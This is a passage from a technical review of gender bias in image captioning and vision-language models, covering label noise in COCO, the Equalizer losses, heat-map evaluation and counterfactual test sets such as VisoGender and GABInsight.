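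Meister and colleagues argue that when a classifier answers "female", it may really be predicting which gender is most likely to hold an umbrella. This is a fair description when the person in the photograph is covered, but it is less convincing when the person is clearly visible, because the person alone is then enough for nearly the full score.

The audit undermines the assumption that a photograph contains no evidence of gender once the person is covered. Some repairs rely on this assumption, including the masking loss of Burns and colleagues. Meister and colleagues also examined a method that trains a network to erase whatever reveals gender, and found that 76.8% of the pixels it erased were in the background. But people fill less than a fifth of a typical COCO image, so erasing pixels at random would probably have taken at least as large a share from the background.

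### Labels that already contain a guess

Another problem with the COCO scores is that the gender labels come from captions. Meister and colleagues tightened the rule that Burns and colleagues followed, requiring at least two gendered captions out of five instead of one. But if two annotators guess "man" from a motorcycle, a classifier that makes the same guess still counts as correct.

Bhargava collected captions of this kind, including five for a photograph of a snowboarder who is too small and too well covered for their gender to be clear. Two annotators wrote "woman", one wrote "man", one wrote "guy" and one wrote "snowboarder". The COCO training set has 615 images in which every caption describes a single person but the annotators disagree about whether that person is male or female.

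These disagreements are easy to find, but when annotators share an expectation, their guesses agree and look like reliable labels. Of five people who described a dark figure surfing a river, three wrote "man" and two wrote "person". For someone sitting under a red umbrella by the water, three wrote "woman" and two wrote "person". The usual rules would accept both gender labels because no annotator contradicted another. Bhargava had the impression that unsupported guesses of "man" were much more common than guesses of "woman", but could not count them because no automatic search can pick out the photographs where gender is impossible to see.

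The annotators' disagreements also lean toward "man". Bhargava found 77 images where four captions described a woman and one described a man, and 47 with the reverse. All five annotators agreed on a woman in 3,012 images and on a man in 5,058. Relative to those totals, a lone "man" among captions of a woman was nearly three times as common as a lone "woman" among captions of a man.

Captions sometimes supply a gender that isn't visible in the photograph. Zhao, Wang and Russakovsky (2021), in *Understanding and Evaluating Racial Biases in Image Captioning*, paid annotators to label the gender of 28,315 people in COCO directly, with "unsure" as an option. They then checked 5,413 labels that earlier work had derived from captions using a looser rule that required only one gendered caption. The two sets of labels agreed on 66.3% of the images and contradicted each other on 1.4%. The remaining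 32.3% had no reliable single gender, for instance because the person was too small or the image showed both men and women.

The captions rarely contradict an image that shows a person clearly, but they often provide a gender label when the image has no clear view of one person. Stricter labeling rules do better. The two-caption rule matches direct labels 85.4% of the time. Tang and colleagues used only photographs of one person. They checked 400 by hand and found that 92% of the "women" labels and 95% of the "men" labels were correct. Most of the wrong labels were on images where the evidence was too vague.

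Meister and colleagues conclude from the 85.4% that label noise doesn't significantly affect their results. That conclusion would be safer if the errors were random, because random errors push an AUC towards 50%, while errors from guessing gender by the setting push it up. The OpenImages labels come from annotations of each person's perceived gender, not from captions, and the setting predicted gender less well there, as one would expect if guessed labels had inflated the COCO score. But the two datasets differ in too many other ways for the comparison to show how large the inflation is.

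### A captioner that judges gender from the person alone

Bhargava responded by splitting captioning into two steps. The first step replaced "man" and "woman" in the COCO captions with "person", and "boy" and "girl" with "youngster", then trained a captioning model on these gender-neutral captions. In the second, a separate classifier labeled a crop of the person as male, female or indeterminate, and a program put the corresponding word back into the caption.

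One version of the classifier used everything inside a box around the person, and the other used only the body. The table compares both with an ordinary captioning model from 2018, using the gendered words Bhargava extracted from that model's captions.

| Correct answers | Ordinary captioner | Box around the person | Body only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 85.5% | 85.6% | 86.0% |
| Women | 66.3% | 83.3% | 81.0% |
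| Indeterminate | 44.1% | 47.3% | 42.9% |

The box classifier mistook about 12% of women for men, a large improvement over the captioner's roughly 25%. It mistook slightly more men for women, about 6% compared with the captioner's 5%.

The classifier had advantages besides the missing background. Its training weighted mistakes on women three times as heavily as mistakes on men, which by itself encourages the answer "female". It also learned from images chosen for their consistent labels, and cropping made small figures larger. A fair test of the setting's effect would have trained a second classifier the same way on whole photographs.

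The test set included 134 people whom at least four of the five annotators had described in gender-neutral terms. Even with the setting removed, the box classifier assigned a gender to more than half of them, and labeled them "male" about twice as often as "female". The gender of some of these people may have been identifiable, since an annotator can write "person" as a matter of style.

Bhargava also tested the finished captions on 182 images with unusual pairings, such as women with snowboards and men knitting. The captions' CIDEr score, which measures similarity to human captions, rose from 0.768 to 0.842 for images of women and from 0.705 to 0.827 for images of men. But the gains were about as large before the program had put any gendered words back, when both systems' captions were neutral. Those scores rose from 0.853 to 0.913 for women and from 0.733 to 0.862 for men. Most of the benefit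 therefore seems to come from the rest of the caption. Bhargava suggests that a model which never writes "man" is less likely to produce the words that often follow it, such as "in a suit and tie", although one of the neutral model's captions still ended in "a tie and a tie". If the suggestion is right, the gain comes from weakening the link from gender to objects and is little evidence about the shortcut from objects to gender.

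On the full test set, CIDEr fell slightly, from 0.902 to 0.893. The ordinary test images pair gender with setting in the same way as the training images, so a captioner that stops relying on those pairings doesn't score higher on them.

### Counting at the scale of the web

COCO has about 118,000 training images, whereas models such as CLIP learn from hundreds of millions. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues, 2025) labels the people in LAION-400M, a dataset of roughly 400 million images and captions from the web. Researchers have trained several public CLIP models on this dataset, so they can compare its contents directly with what those models learned.

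A detector drew boxes around the people, and Girrbach and colleagues discarded boxes less than 30 pixels wide or high, because automatic gender labels become unreliable below that size. This left about 200 million boxes in 108 million images. Three VLMs then labelled each box in a sample of 3 million as female, male, mixed or unclear. Girrbach and colleagues trained a faster classifier on 100,000 of these boxes on which the models largely agreed, then ran it over the whole collection.

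The classifier labeled 42% of the boxes male and 35% female, or 1.2 men for every woman. This is a milder imbalance than the ratio of 2.0 that Zhao, Wang and Russakovsky found by labeling people in COCO directly. In a check of 648 images, the classifier never labeled someone male whom human annotators had labeled female, or the reverse. It does have a small context shortcut itself, because it sometimes relied on clothing and other context to assign a gender when most of the person was hidden and the annotators had chosen "unclear".

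Girrbach and colleagues next asked whether counts in the data predict associations in the models. For each of 2,261 words for social roles, such as "sailor" or "client", they found the captions containing the word and computed the share of women among images showing only women or only men. They then measured how CLIP associates the same word c with gender:

d(c) = [mean score of c with images of women − mean score of c with images of men] / standard deviation of all the scores.

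A straight line through the 2,261 points explained 57%, 64% or 71% of the variation in d(c), depending on which photographs represented women and men. For two versions of Stable Diffusion, a model that generates images from text, the measure was the number of women in 100 generated pictures per word, and the line explained 64% and 63% of the variation. The Stable Diffusion models were trained on parts of a larger collection, so the dataset counts are only a stand-in for counts from their real training data.

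Girrbach and colleagues summarize this by saying that 60% to 70% of the models' gender bias is predictable from the data. The figure measures how well the counts predict the words' order and relative spacing, not how much of the bias the data cause. A model that doubled every association in its data would still fit a straight line perfectly, so the explained part may include amplification. The unexplained part includes labeling errors and indirect links, where a word picks up an association from words that often appear with it. Fitting curves instead of straight lines raised the figure by only one to three percentage points.

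The counts are indirect evidence for context shortcuts, because they pair the gender of people in the image with words for roles in the caption. They show that CLIP can reproduce a simple co-occurrence in web data quite closely. A direct test would count kitchens and workshops in the images, then check whether CLIP matches pictures of those places with "woman" or "man".

In another analysis, Girrbach and colleagues had a VLM describe each person, including the surroundings, and looked for topics that were unusually common in each group's descriptions. Ice hockey and motor racing were among the top 20 topics for white men, and flowers and weddings were among the top 20 for white women. Surfing was in the top 20 for white women but not for white men, whereas 90% of COCO's surfboard images contain only men. The analysis matches topics to descriptions only roughly, and beach photographs may partly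 explain why surfing ranks highly for white women, since "surf and swim" is on the same list. Even so, a model trained on web data may not associate surfboards with men the way a model trained on COCO might.

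## Captioning experiments that mask the person and map where the model looks

A dataset audit can find clues about gender in photographs, but a captioning model may use only some of them. In 2018, Burns and colleagues trained a captioner to rely less on the setting, then used heat maps to check which parts of the photograph influenced its gendered words.

They started from an existing captioner called Show and Tell, in which an image network turns the photograph into features and a recurrent network then writes the caption word by word. They trained it on all of COCO for a million steps, then for another 500,000 steps on COCO photographs whose captions implied either a man or a woman, and used the result as their baseline. Their own model, Equalizer, uses the same networks but adds two terms to the training loss.

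### The two added losses

The first term uses photographs with the person covered. Burns and colleagues filled in the person's outline with the average colour of the image, which gives a masked photograph I′. Wherever the human caption has a gendered word, the Appearance Confusion Loss adds

|p(woman | w₁, …, wₜ₋₁, I′) − p(man | w₁, …, wₜ₋₁, I′)|.

If the model gives "woman" a probability of 0.5 and "man" 0.3 for a cook who is masked out of the photograph, the loss is 0.2. The loss falls to zero when the two words are equally likely, including when both have zero probability and the model writes "person". On masked photographs, this loss replaces the usual reward for matching the annotator's gendered word, but the model still learns the other words, such as "kitchen", normally.

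The second term, the Confident Loss, applies to unmasked photographs. For a woman it is

p(man | w₁, …, wₜ₋₁, I) / [p(woman | w₁, …, wₜ₋₁, I) + ε],

and for a man the two words change places. The small constant ε prevents division by zero. Probabilities of 0.5 for "woman", 0.2 for "man" and 0.3 for "person" give a loss of about 0.4. So do 0.10, 0.04 and 0.86, which means the model can favor "person" without a penalty from this term, as long as it ranks the two gendered words correctly.

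The ratio also penalises confident mistakes heavily. If the model gives "man" a probability of 0.80 and "woman" 0.01 for a woman on a snowboard, the Confident Loss is about 80, while the ordinary cross-entropy loss is 4.6. Rare photographs that contradict the usual pairing can therefore strongly influence training.

The full loss is

L = L(cross-entropy) + 10 L(confusion) + L(confident).

### Fewer wrong words, and more neutral ones

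Burns and colleagues compared Equalizer with the baseline and with two simpler fixes. One repeated photographs of women during training until both genders appeared equally often. The other multiplied the ordinary loss on gendered words by ten. The table gives the percentage of captions with the right gender, the wrong gender or no gender.

| Model | Women: right | Women: wrong | Women: neutral | Men: right | Men: wrong | Men: neutral |
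|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 46.3 | 34.1 | 19.6 | 75.1 | 4.2 | 20.7 |
| Equal numbers of men and women | 47.7 | 33.8 | 18.5 | 75.9 | 4.4 | 19.7 |
| Gendered words weighted tenfold | 60.6 | 29.8 | 9.6 | 87.8 | 7.0 | 5.2 |
| Equalizer | 57.4 | 13.0 | 29.6 | 59.0 | 4.6 | 36.4 |

Equalizer gave the wrong gender for women 21 percentage points less often than the baseline. The share of correct captions rose by 11 points and the share of neutral ones by 10, so about half of the improvement came from using words like "person" more often. For men, the extra neutral captions replaced correct ones, and the error rate rose slightly.

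Counting only captions that name a gender removes some of this effect. In those captions, the share of women described as men fell from 42% to 18%, while the share of men described as women rose from 5% to 7%. If Equalizer were simply more likely to write "woman", it would probably have misnamed many more men. But it may have written "person" for the hardest photographs, which would make its remaining captions look more accurate.

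Whether the extra neutral words are a fault depends on how often people would use them. Burns and colleagues counted a photograph as gendered if a minimum number of its five annotators had mentioned gender. Equalizer was less accurate than the other models when the minimum was one, because it used neutral words too often, but more accurate when the minimum was three. Equalizer's score on METEOR, which measures similarity to human captions, fell from 25.2 to 24.3.

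Equalizing the numbers of men and women in training barely changed the results. Burns and colleagues suggest that this is because balancing doesn't change which objects appear with which gender. If umbrellas appear mostly with women, for example, they still do after photographs of women are repeated. Repeating photographs also adds no new women, and every model started from weights already trained for a million steps on unbalanced data.

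Burns and colleagues also tested the models on 500 photographs of women and 500 of men. The baseline's error rate rose from 12.8% on the usual test set to 19.3%, while Equalizer's rose from 7.0% to 8.1%. The larger share of women is enough to explain the baseline's rise, since its error rates for women and men in the table average 19.2%. They did not match the settings in which the men and women appeared, so the test does not isolate reliance on the setting.

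### How much the masking contributed

Most of Equalizer's improvement seems to come from the Confident Loss, which involves no masking. With that loss alone, the overall error rate was 7.6%, compared with 7.0% for the full model and 12.8% for the baseline. With the masking loss alone, it was 12.4% in the conference version of the study and 9.6% in the later version. Masking helped more on the test set with equal numbers of men and women, where adding it to the Confident Loss lowered the error rate from 10.1% to 8.1%.

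Burns and colleagues also captioned test photographs with the person masked. They treat a 1:1 ratio of captions about men to captions about women as ideal, because the mask hides the evidence of gender. Equalizer's ratio was 1.98. The ratio was 2.87 with the masking loss alone, 3.45 with the Confident Loss alone, and higher still for all the other models.

A model that gave the two words almost equal probabilities could still miss this target, because always choosing the likelier word exaggerates a small difference. The ratio is also a poor measure of reliance on the setting, because a model that used only the setting, writing "woman" for every kitchen and "man" for every baseball field, could reach exactly 1.

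The mask also leaves the person's outline visible, so a gendered word for a masked figure may come from that outline rather than the setting. The outline is evidence about the person, but the Appearance Confusion Loss trains the model to ignore it in masked photographs.

Another difficulty is that ordinary photographs don't contain flat, single-coloured human figures, so Equalizer could learn to recognise these figures and give "man" and "woman" equal probabilities only when it detects one. In normal photographs it could keep using the kitchen, which lowers the cross-entropy loss. This strategy would satisfy both parts of the training, and a test on photographs masked in the same way would not reveal it.

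The drop from 10.1% to 8.1% is some evidence that masking changed the captions of normal photographs too. A stronger test would cover people in a way not used in training, or keep the setting and replace one visible person with another.

### Kitchens and umbrellas

In the photographs with kitchens, there were 0.946 women for every man, but the baseline's captions had a ratio of only 0.586. The baseline therefore wrote "woman" too rarely in kitchens, when it should have written it too often if its main fault were a rule linking kitchens to women.

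This shortfall matches the model's general overuse of "man". The error rates above imply about 0.40 women per man in the labels across the whole test set, and 0.26 in the baseline's captions. The captions' ratio is a little over a third too low both overall and in kitchens. The ratio of women to men in kitchens was about 2.3 times the overall ratio in the labels, and almost the same multiple in the captions.

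On average, then, the baseline reproduced the link between kitchens and women without exaggerating it, but it still gave the wrong gender in 27.7% of kitchen photographs. Equalizer lowered that to 18.1% and brought the ratio to about 1.0, slightly above the true value.

Umbrellas are a clearer example of a context shortcut. Women accounted for 40% of the human captions that mentioned a person with an umbrella, but 64% of the baseline model's. Since the baseline wrote "man" too often in general, this excess of women suggests that it was responding to the umbrella or to something that usually appears with it.

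For umbrellas, Equalizer did better on one measure and worse on another. The share of captions about women fell to 56%, closer to the human figure of 40%. But its ratio of women to men was 2.34 away from the true ratio, compared with 1.07 for the baseline.

Both results can be true because only the first measure counts neutral captions. In an invented example, the baseline writes "woman" for 64% of photographs, "man" for 26% and "person" for 10%, a ratio of about 2.5 women per man. Equalizer writes "woman" for 56%, "man" for 16% and "person" for 28%, which raises the ratio to 3.5. The extra neutral captions mostly replace "man", so "woman" makes up a larger share of the remaining gendered captions.

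Burns and colleagues chose ten words strongly linked to one gender, and the error rates for these words further complicate the findings. The first five words are associated with women in the training data, and the last five with men.

| Word | Baseline | Confident Loss only | Equalizer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Umbrella | 30.3% | 21.0% | 17.6% |
| Kitchen | 27.7% | 15.7% | 18.1% |
| Cell phone | 17.2% | 14.5% | 11.9% |
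| Table | 20.0% | 10.0% | 11.9% |
| Food | 15.4% | 8.5% | 12.8% |
| Skateboard | 2.8% | 2.0% | 3.1% |
| Baseball | 7.2% | 8.5% | 11.3% |
| Tie | 1.7% | 2.1% | 1.1% |
| Motorcycle | 8.3% | 5.4% | 6.4% |
| Snowboard | 7.3% | 3.1% | 8.1% |

Equalizer made fewer errors than the baseline for all five words associated with women, but more for skateboards, baseball and snowboards. For seven of the ten words, the version trained without masking did better than the full Equalizer model, even though masking should have been most useful in these settings. In snowboard photographs, the version without masking had an error rate of 3.1%, compared with 8.1% for the full model.

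The low error rates for the male-associated words do not rule out a shortcut, because a model that guessed gender from the setting would usually be right in those photographs.

### What the heat maps measure

Error counts cannot show whether a correct word came from the person or the setting, so Burns and colleagues made two kinds of heat map for the words "man" and "woman". One used Grad-CAM, a method that Selvaraju (2016) proposed partly for identifying dataset bias. It uses the last feature maps of the image network, which are grids of numbers that respond to different visual patterns. If y is the model's score for a word and Aₖ is feature map k, the heat map is

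H = max(0, Σₖ aₖ Aₖ),

where aₖ is the average of ∂y/∂Aₖ over all positions in the grid. A region gets a high value when it activates features that would raise the score for the word. In this captioner the grid had only 8 by 8 cells, which the researchers enlarged to the size of the photograph.

To make the other kind of map, an occlusion map, the researchers resized each photograph to 299 by 299 pixels, divided it into a 10 by 10 grid and blacked out one square at a time. For each version they recorded −log p(w), where w is the correct gendered word. A square matters more if covering it makes that word less likely.

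They then scored both kinds of map with the "pointing game", in which a map scores a hit if its highest-valued point lies within the person's outline and a miss otherwise. They gave every model the human caption up to the gendered word, so the scores compare the evidence for the same correct word. The test used the 500 women and 500 men described above.

| Model | Grad-CAM hits | Occlusion hits |
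|---|---|---|
| Random point | 21.0% | 21.3% |
| Baseline | 37.0% | 42.8% |
| Equal numbers of men and women | 35.8% | 45.3% |
| Gendered words weighted tenfold | 39.9% | 49.8% |
| Masking loss only | 40.4% | 47.8% |
| Confident Loss only | 43.8% | 51.1% |
| Equalizer | 47.5% | 53.7% |

The baseline's strongest evidence fell on the person more often than chance would predict, but in fewer than half of the photographs. Burns and colleagues take this as quantitative confirmation that the model often used the setting. Equalizer's peak fell on the person most often on both maps, though its Grad-CAM peak still missed the person in more than half of the photographs. The Confident Loss alone produced most of the improvement, as it did for the error rates.

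When a map missed the person and peaked on an object, umbrellas, benches and suitcases were more common for "woman", and trucks, couches and pizzas were more common for "man". The average gap between the genders was 0.12 for the baseline and 0.08 for Equalizer. These differences are better evidence of a context shortcut than the hit rate, because maps that peaked at random would not favor different objects for different words.

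The hit rate is hard to interpret because it depends only on where each map peaks. Suppose covering a tennis racquet raises −log p("man") by 0.3, and covering any one of ten squares on the player raises it by 0.2. The map peaks on the racquet, so it counts as a miss. But if the effects add up, the player contributes 2.0 in total, nearly seven times as much as the racquet.

Masking one square at a time is especially likely to understate how much the model relies on a person's appearance, because that appearance offers several clues at once. If a square hides the face, the model can still use the hair and clothes, so the correct word may remain almost as likely. A small object such as a racquet can fit within one square and be hidden completely.

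Grad-CAM has a different problem with location, because each cell in the last layer of an image network combines information from a large part of the photograph. A peak beside the person can therefore depend on the person's pixels. The map also has only 64 cells, which is too few to place its peak reliably on a person who appears small in the photograph.

### Guiding the model's attention

Some captioners compute a map of the photograph as part of writing each word. They give every location k a weight αₜ,ₖ, with the weights adding up to 1, and combine the local image features vₖ into

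cₜ = Σₖ αₜ,ₖ vₖ.

The model then uses cₜ to choose the next word. Tang and colleagues tried to move these attention weights away from the setting when the next word is gendered.

Their first test set, COCO-GB V1, is the balanced one described earlier, with 500 photographs of each gender. The average share of men across 80 object types is 52%, compared with 65% in the training data. One attention model, AdapAtt, had an error rate of 5.5% on the usual test set and 15.3% on this one. It misidentified 26.8% of the women in the balanced set as men.

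Three models with attention misnamed 22.6% of women on average, compared with 15.8% for two models without it. Tang and colleagues suggest that attention makes it easier to learn biases from the context. But the evidence is thin, because one of the attention models misnamed 16.3%, about the same as the models without attention. Two models that also received features from an object detector misnamed only about 9%.

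The guided-attention model writes two captions for each training photograph. For the first, it learns to match the human caption and records where it attends when it writes the gendered word. The training procedure then hides the regions with the most attention and has the model caption what is left. The target for this second caption replaces "woman" or "man" with "person" but still mentions the objects.

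If the model attended to a laptop when it wrote "man", the laptop is removed from the second image, and the model is less able to write "laptop" in the second caption. This raises the loss, so training discourages the model from attending to objects the caption needs to mention when it writes a word like "man". The full loss is the first caption's loss plus 0.1 times the second's. This method doesn't require an outline of the person, but another version of the model was also trained with outlines for 10% of the photographs.

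Tang and colleagues also made a harder split, COCO-GB V2, by moving photographs with unusual pairings of gender and object from the training data to the test set. A model might train mostly on men with skateboards and then be tested on women with skateboards. The table shows the percentage of men and of women whose gender the models got wrong.

| Model | V1 women | V1 men | V2 women | V2 men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
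| Ordinary attention | 25.1 | 4.4 | 28.3 | 4.9 |
| Equal numbers of men and women | 24.3 | 7.4 | 25.5 | 11.5 |
| Outlines only | 21.1 | 8.6 | 25.1 | 6.2 |
| Guided attention | 16.9 | 4.2 | 18.0 | 10.7 |
| Guided attention and outlines | 13.1 | 4.0 | 15.2 | 8.1 |

On V1, guided attention lowered the error rate for women by about a third without raising it for men. Unlike Equalizer, it did so without using more neutral words. The share of neutral captions fell from 22.7% to 21.1% for women and from 32.9% to 18.5% for men.

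The result on V2 is less favorable. Errors on women fell from 28.3% to 18.0%, but errors on men more than doubled. With both genders weighted equally, the average error rate fell only from 16.6% to 14.4%. The researchers' fairness measure, which compares outcomes for men and women, improved from 0.094 to 0.008. Part of that improvement came from worse results for men, whose share of correct captions fell from 77.9% to 68.9%.

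The ordinary attention model's results on V2 also suggest that the setting was only part of the problem. The model misnamed 25.1% of women when the pairings were balanced and 28.3% when they were reversed, a small increase for a severe change. The comparison is rough because the two splits differ in their training photographs as well as their tests.

### Whether the maps explain the errors

If the setting causes the errors, models that attend more to the person should get gender right more often. Tang and colleagues' results on V1 fit this only loosely. The ordinary model placed 23.4% of its attention on the person when it wrote a gendered word. Guided attention raised this to 25.6%, and training on outlines alone raised it to 29.0%. But the outlines-only model gave the wrong gender for 21.1% of women and 8.6% of men, both higher error rates than the guided model's.

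The pointing game gives a similar result. Guided attention raised the hit rate from 61.1% to 64.2%, a small change compared with the drop in errors on women. The outlines-only model scored almost the same, 63.9%, even though it had higher error rates. A model can look at a person and still misread their appearance, and the features at the person's location may already contain information about the surroundings.

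Research on heat maps in general gives further reason for caution. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether such maps depend on what a model has learned. In one test, they replaced the model's trained weights with random ones, layer by layer. In another, they trained models on shuffled labels, which had no real relationship to the images. A useful map should change substantially in both tests.

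Adebayo and colleagues tested whether the maps change when a model's weights are randomized. Grad-CAM's maps changed, but those from Guided Grad-CAM, a variant that adds fine detail, stayed almost the same. The researchers also found that a simple edge detector, which uses no trained model, produced images strikingly similar to some of the maps. Someone who judges a map by whether it highlights something sensible could therefore trust one that doesn't reflect what the model learned.

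Burns and colleagues used plain Grad-CAM, so this failure doesn't affect their results. But passing the test shows only that a map depends on the trained model, not that the region with the highest value caused the model to produce the word.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argues that the result of the weight test depends on the images. In its experiments, each image contained more than one object and the model learned to classify only one of them, so the researchers knew which object the map should highlight. Simple gradient maps highlighted the correct object, and so did guided backpropagation, which had failed the original tests.

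This is encouraging for heat maps, and the design resembles the problem of separating a cook from a kitchen. But the researchers knew the right answer only because they had built the task themselves. With an ordinary captioner, nobody knows in advance how much the player and the court each contribute to the choice of the word "man", so there is no correct map to compare against.

Occlusion maps avoid part of this problem because they measure how the model's output changes when part of the image is covered. But the black squares that cover it are as unnatural as the flat figures in Burns and colleagues' masked photographs, so a drop in the probability of "man" may be partly due to the strangeness of the image.

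### Current models on ordinary photographs

Error rates as high as those Burns and colleagues reported have almost disappeared on ordinary COCO photographs. Xiang and colleagues gave six open models 2,130 photographs of single people, half of them women, and asked for a one-sentence description. Without example captions, the models named the wrong gender in 0.05% to 0.94% of photographs. The highest error rate for women was 1.78%, compared with 34.1% for the 2018 baseline. The two newest models, InternVL3.5 and Qwen3-VL, each made about four errors.

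Neutral captions explain some of the low error rates. Phi-3.5-vision had the lowest error rate but named a gender in only 21% of its captions. MiniCPM-o 2.6 is a better comparison with the old baseline because it named a gender for 93.5% of the women, compared with about 80% for the baseline, and was wrong for only six of 1,065.

The newer test also has cleaner labels. Xiang and colleagues used genders that annotators had assigned directly and kept only clear cases, whereas Burns and colleagues inferred gender from captions. Cleaner labels can't explain the whole improvement, because Tang and colleagues' caption-based labels were mostly correct too, and several of their models still got the gender of about a quarter of the women wrong. Some current models may also have learned from the same photographs, since COCO is a common source of training data.

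Six errors are too few to compare kitchens with umbrellas, as Burns and colleagues could do for their baseline.

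## Test images that set the person against the setting

Ordinary photographs rarely show people in settings associated with the other gender, so researchers have collected or made images that do. The clearest design uses four images, which show a woman and a man in each of two settings.

### Two people in two settings

Let p(w, A) be the probability that a model writes "woman" for a woman in setting A, and p(m, A) the probability that it writes "woman" for a man in that setting. The setting effect is the average change when the person stays the same and the setting changes from B to A:

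setting effect = ½ [p(w, A) − p(w, B)] + ½ [p(m, A) − p(m, B)].

The appearance effect is the average change when the setting stays the same and a woman replaces a man:

appearance effect = ½ [p(w, A) − p(m, A)] + ½ [p(w, B) − p(m, B)].

Here is an invented example in which A is a kitchen and B is a workshop.

| Probability of "woman" | Clear people | Blurred people |
|---|---|---|
| Woman in the kitchen | 0.98 | 0.80 |
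| Woman in the workshop | 0.90 | 0.45 |
| Man in the kitchen | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Man in the workshop | 0.03 | 0.25 |
| Setting effect | 0.085 | 0.35 |
| Appearance effect | 0.865 | 0.20 |

When the people are clear, a model that always writes the more likely word gets all four images right, so the setting effect of 0.085 does not change the captions. When the people are blurred, the same model writes "woman" for both people in the kitchen and "man" for both in the workshop, so it gets the man in the kitchen and the woman in the workshop wrong.

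Moving someone from the workshop to the kitchen multiplies the odds of "woman" by a little under five, whether the people are clear or blurred. Replacing the man with the woman multiplies the odds by about 320 when the people are clear, but by only 2.6 when they are blurred.

A fivefold difference between kitchens and workshops in a model's odds of answering "woman" would show overuse of the setting only if the odds of the person being a woman differed by less than that in the training photographs.

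This assumes that both people stand in the same kitchen and that the same woman appears in both settings. Most studies meet only one of these conditions, or neither.

### Photographs of untypical pairings

The simplest conflicting images are real photographs of people in jobs where their gender is uncommon. *VisoGender* (Hall, Abrantes and colleagues, 2023) contains 690 photographs covering 23 occupations, with equal numbers of men and women in each. In 230 of them the worker is alone, and the model has to choose between captions such as "the doctor and his stethoscope" and "the doctor and her stethoscope". In the other 460 the worker appears with a second person, such as a doctor's patient, and the choice is between "his patient" and "her patient".

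The table gives the percentage of correct pronouns for four of the eight models, calculated from the averages and gaps that Hall and colleagues report. CLIP and SLIP are dual-encoder models, and BLIP-2 and GIT write captions.

| Model | Alone: men | Alone: women | With someone of the other gender: men | With someone of the other gender: women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 85 | 99 | 18.5 | 53.5 |
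| SLIP | 84 | 70 | 42.5 | 25.5 |
| BLIP-2 | 87.5 | 96.5 | 64.5 | 55.5 |
| GIT | 92.5 | 99.5 | 24.5 | 71.5 |

When the worker was alone, three of these models made most of their errors on men. But an overall gap between men and women is a poor measure of the setting's effect, because errors on women in some occupations and on men in others could cancel out.

BLIP-2 did better on men in occupations with few women in the US workforce, such as engineering, and better on women in occupations with many, which is the pattern a context shortcut would produce. CLIP showed no such pattern. The evidence from BLIP-2 is ambiguous because the sentence names the job, as in the pronoun test by Xiang and colleagues. Each occupation also has only five men and five women photographed alone, so a single error changes the accuracy for that gender by 20 percentage points.

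CLIP made a different kind of error on photographs of a man and a woman together. It chose "her" for 81.5% of the men who appeared with a woman, but for only 53.5% of the women who appeared with a man. It seems to have often matched the pronoun to the wrong person. Confusing two people is different from inferring gender from a hospital, even though a patient is technically part of the doctor's setting.

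VisoGender tests inference in the relevant direction, from the picture to the person's gender, and has equal numbers of men and women within each occupation. But it doesn't control for setting, so the female engineers, for example, may mostly be in offices and the male engineers on building sites.

*A Large Scale Analysis of Gender Biases in Text-to-Image Generative Models* (2025) reports that a newer model, InternVL2-8B, identified the perceived gender correctly in 228 of 229 of the photographs that show one person. The model was asked only for the person's gender and was not told the job. This is good evidence that an untypical job rarely changes the answer when the person is easy to see, though this test would not detect an effect as small as the one in the "clear people" column.

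### Activities with the expected gender reversed

Photographs of some unusual pairings of gender and activity are hard to find, so Abdollahi, Ghaznavi and colleagues (2024), in *GABInsight*, generated about 5,500 pictures with the image model DALL-E 3. They chose activities for which a language model, filling in the blank in a sentence like "a ___ is repairing", strongly favored "man" or "woman". For each activity, they made pictures of a person of the expected gender and of the other gender, both alone and with someone of the opposite gender present.

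In one test, 12 dual-encoder VLMs each matched pictures to one of two captions. When the person was alone, the models chose the right caption about 80% of the time, whether or not the person had the gender expected for the activity, so the activity didn't noticeably mislead them in these pictures.

The difference appeared when the picture showed both a man and a woman. The captions took the form "a woman is repairing and a man is in the scene", or the same with the genders swapped. Average accuracy was about 13.2 percentage points lower when the person of the unexpected gender performed the activity. Abdollahi and colleagues call this gender-activity binding bias.

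On these pictures, accuracy was a little over 60% when the person was of the expected gender and a little under 50% when they were not. This means the models chose the stereotyped caption for just over half of the pictures it described wrongly, so the gender shown made little difference to their choice.

Much of the preference for the stereotyped caption may come from the text alone. Abdollahi and colleagues compared the vectors for neutral sentences such as "a person is repairing" with the vectors for the same sentences about a man and about a woman. For stereotyped activities, the neutral sentence was closer to the one with the expected gender in 59% to 100% of cases, depending on the model. When the models had to choose between two pictures for one caption, they were right about half the time, no better than guessing.

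The study keeps the activity the same and changes who performs it, but it generates a new background for each picture. It tests inference from activity to gender, as in a context shortcut. However, the 13.2-point drop is in identifying which of two people is doing the repairing, so the models could recognize that the picture contains a man and a woman and still fail.

### The same person on different backgrounds

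To measure the setting's effect directly, a study has to change the background and leave the person untouched. Barlas, Kyriakou and colleagues (2020), in *To “See” is to Stereotype*, did this with 597 portraits of people in identical grey T-shirts, 307 of women and 290 of men. They removed the white background and pasted every portrait onto photographs of eight empty places. Because the person's pixels stayed the same, any change in the results had to come from the background or from how the portrait and background fitted together.

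In December 2019, Barlas and colleagues sent the pictures to five commercial image taggers, which returned a list of keywords (tags) instead of a caption. They counted a person as "woman" if the list had more feminine than masculine tags, as "man" if it had more masculine ones, and as neutral otherwise. Crowdworkers rated each place from 0 (feminine) to 10 (masculine). These are the results for Clarifai, which recognized the places most consistently.

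| Background | Crowd rating | "Woman" | "Man" | Neutral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain white | – | 128 | 359 | 110 |
| Wedding dress shop | 0 | 370 | 115 | 112 |
| Baby nursery | 4 | 217 | 325 | 55 |
| Home kitchen | 4 | 191 | 334 | 72 |
| Kindergarten classroom | 5 | 164 | 412 | 21 |
| University classroom | 5 | 173 | 283 | 141 |
| Professional kitchen | 7 | 57 | 342 | 198 |
| Sports bar | 7 | 250 | 307 | 40 |
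| Mechanic's garage | 9 | 17 | 404 | 176 |

The same 597 people produced 370 "women" in the wedding dress shop and 17 in the garage. Barlas and colleagues also report a score that combines missed women with men wrongly tagged as women:

F₁ = 2c / (n + 307),

where c is the number of women tagged correctly and n is the total number of people tagged as women. For the shop, F₁ was 0.88 and n was 370, so c was about 298. The same calculation for the garage fills in a two-by-two table.

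| Share tagged "woman" | Wedding dress shop | Garage |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 97% | about 5% |
| Men | 25% | about 0% |

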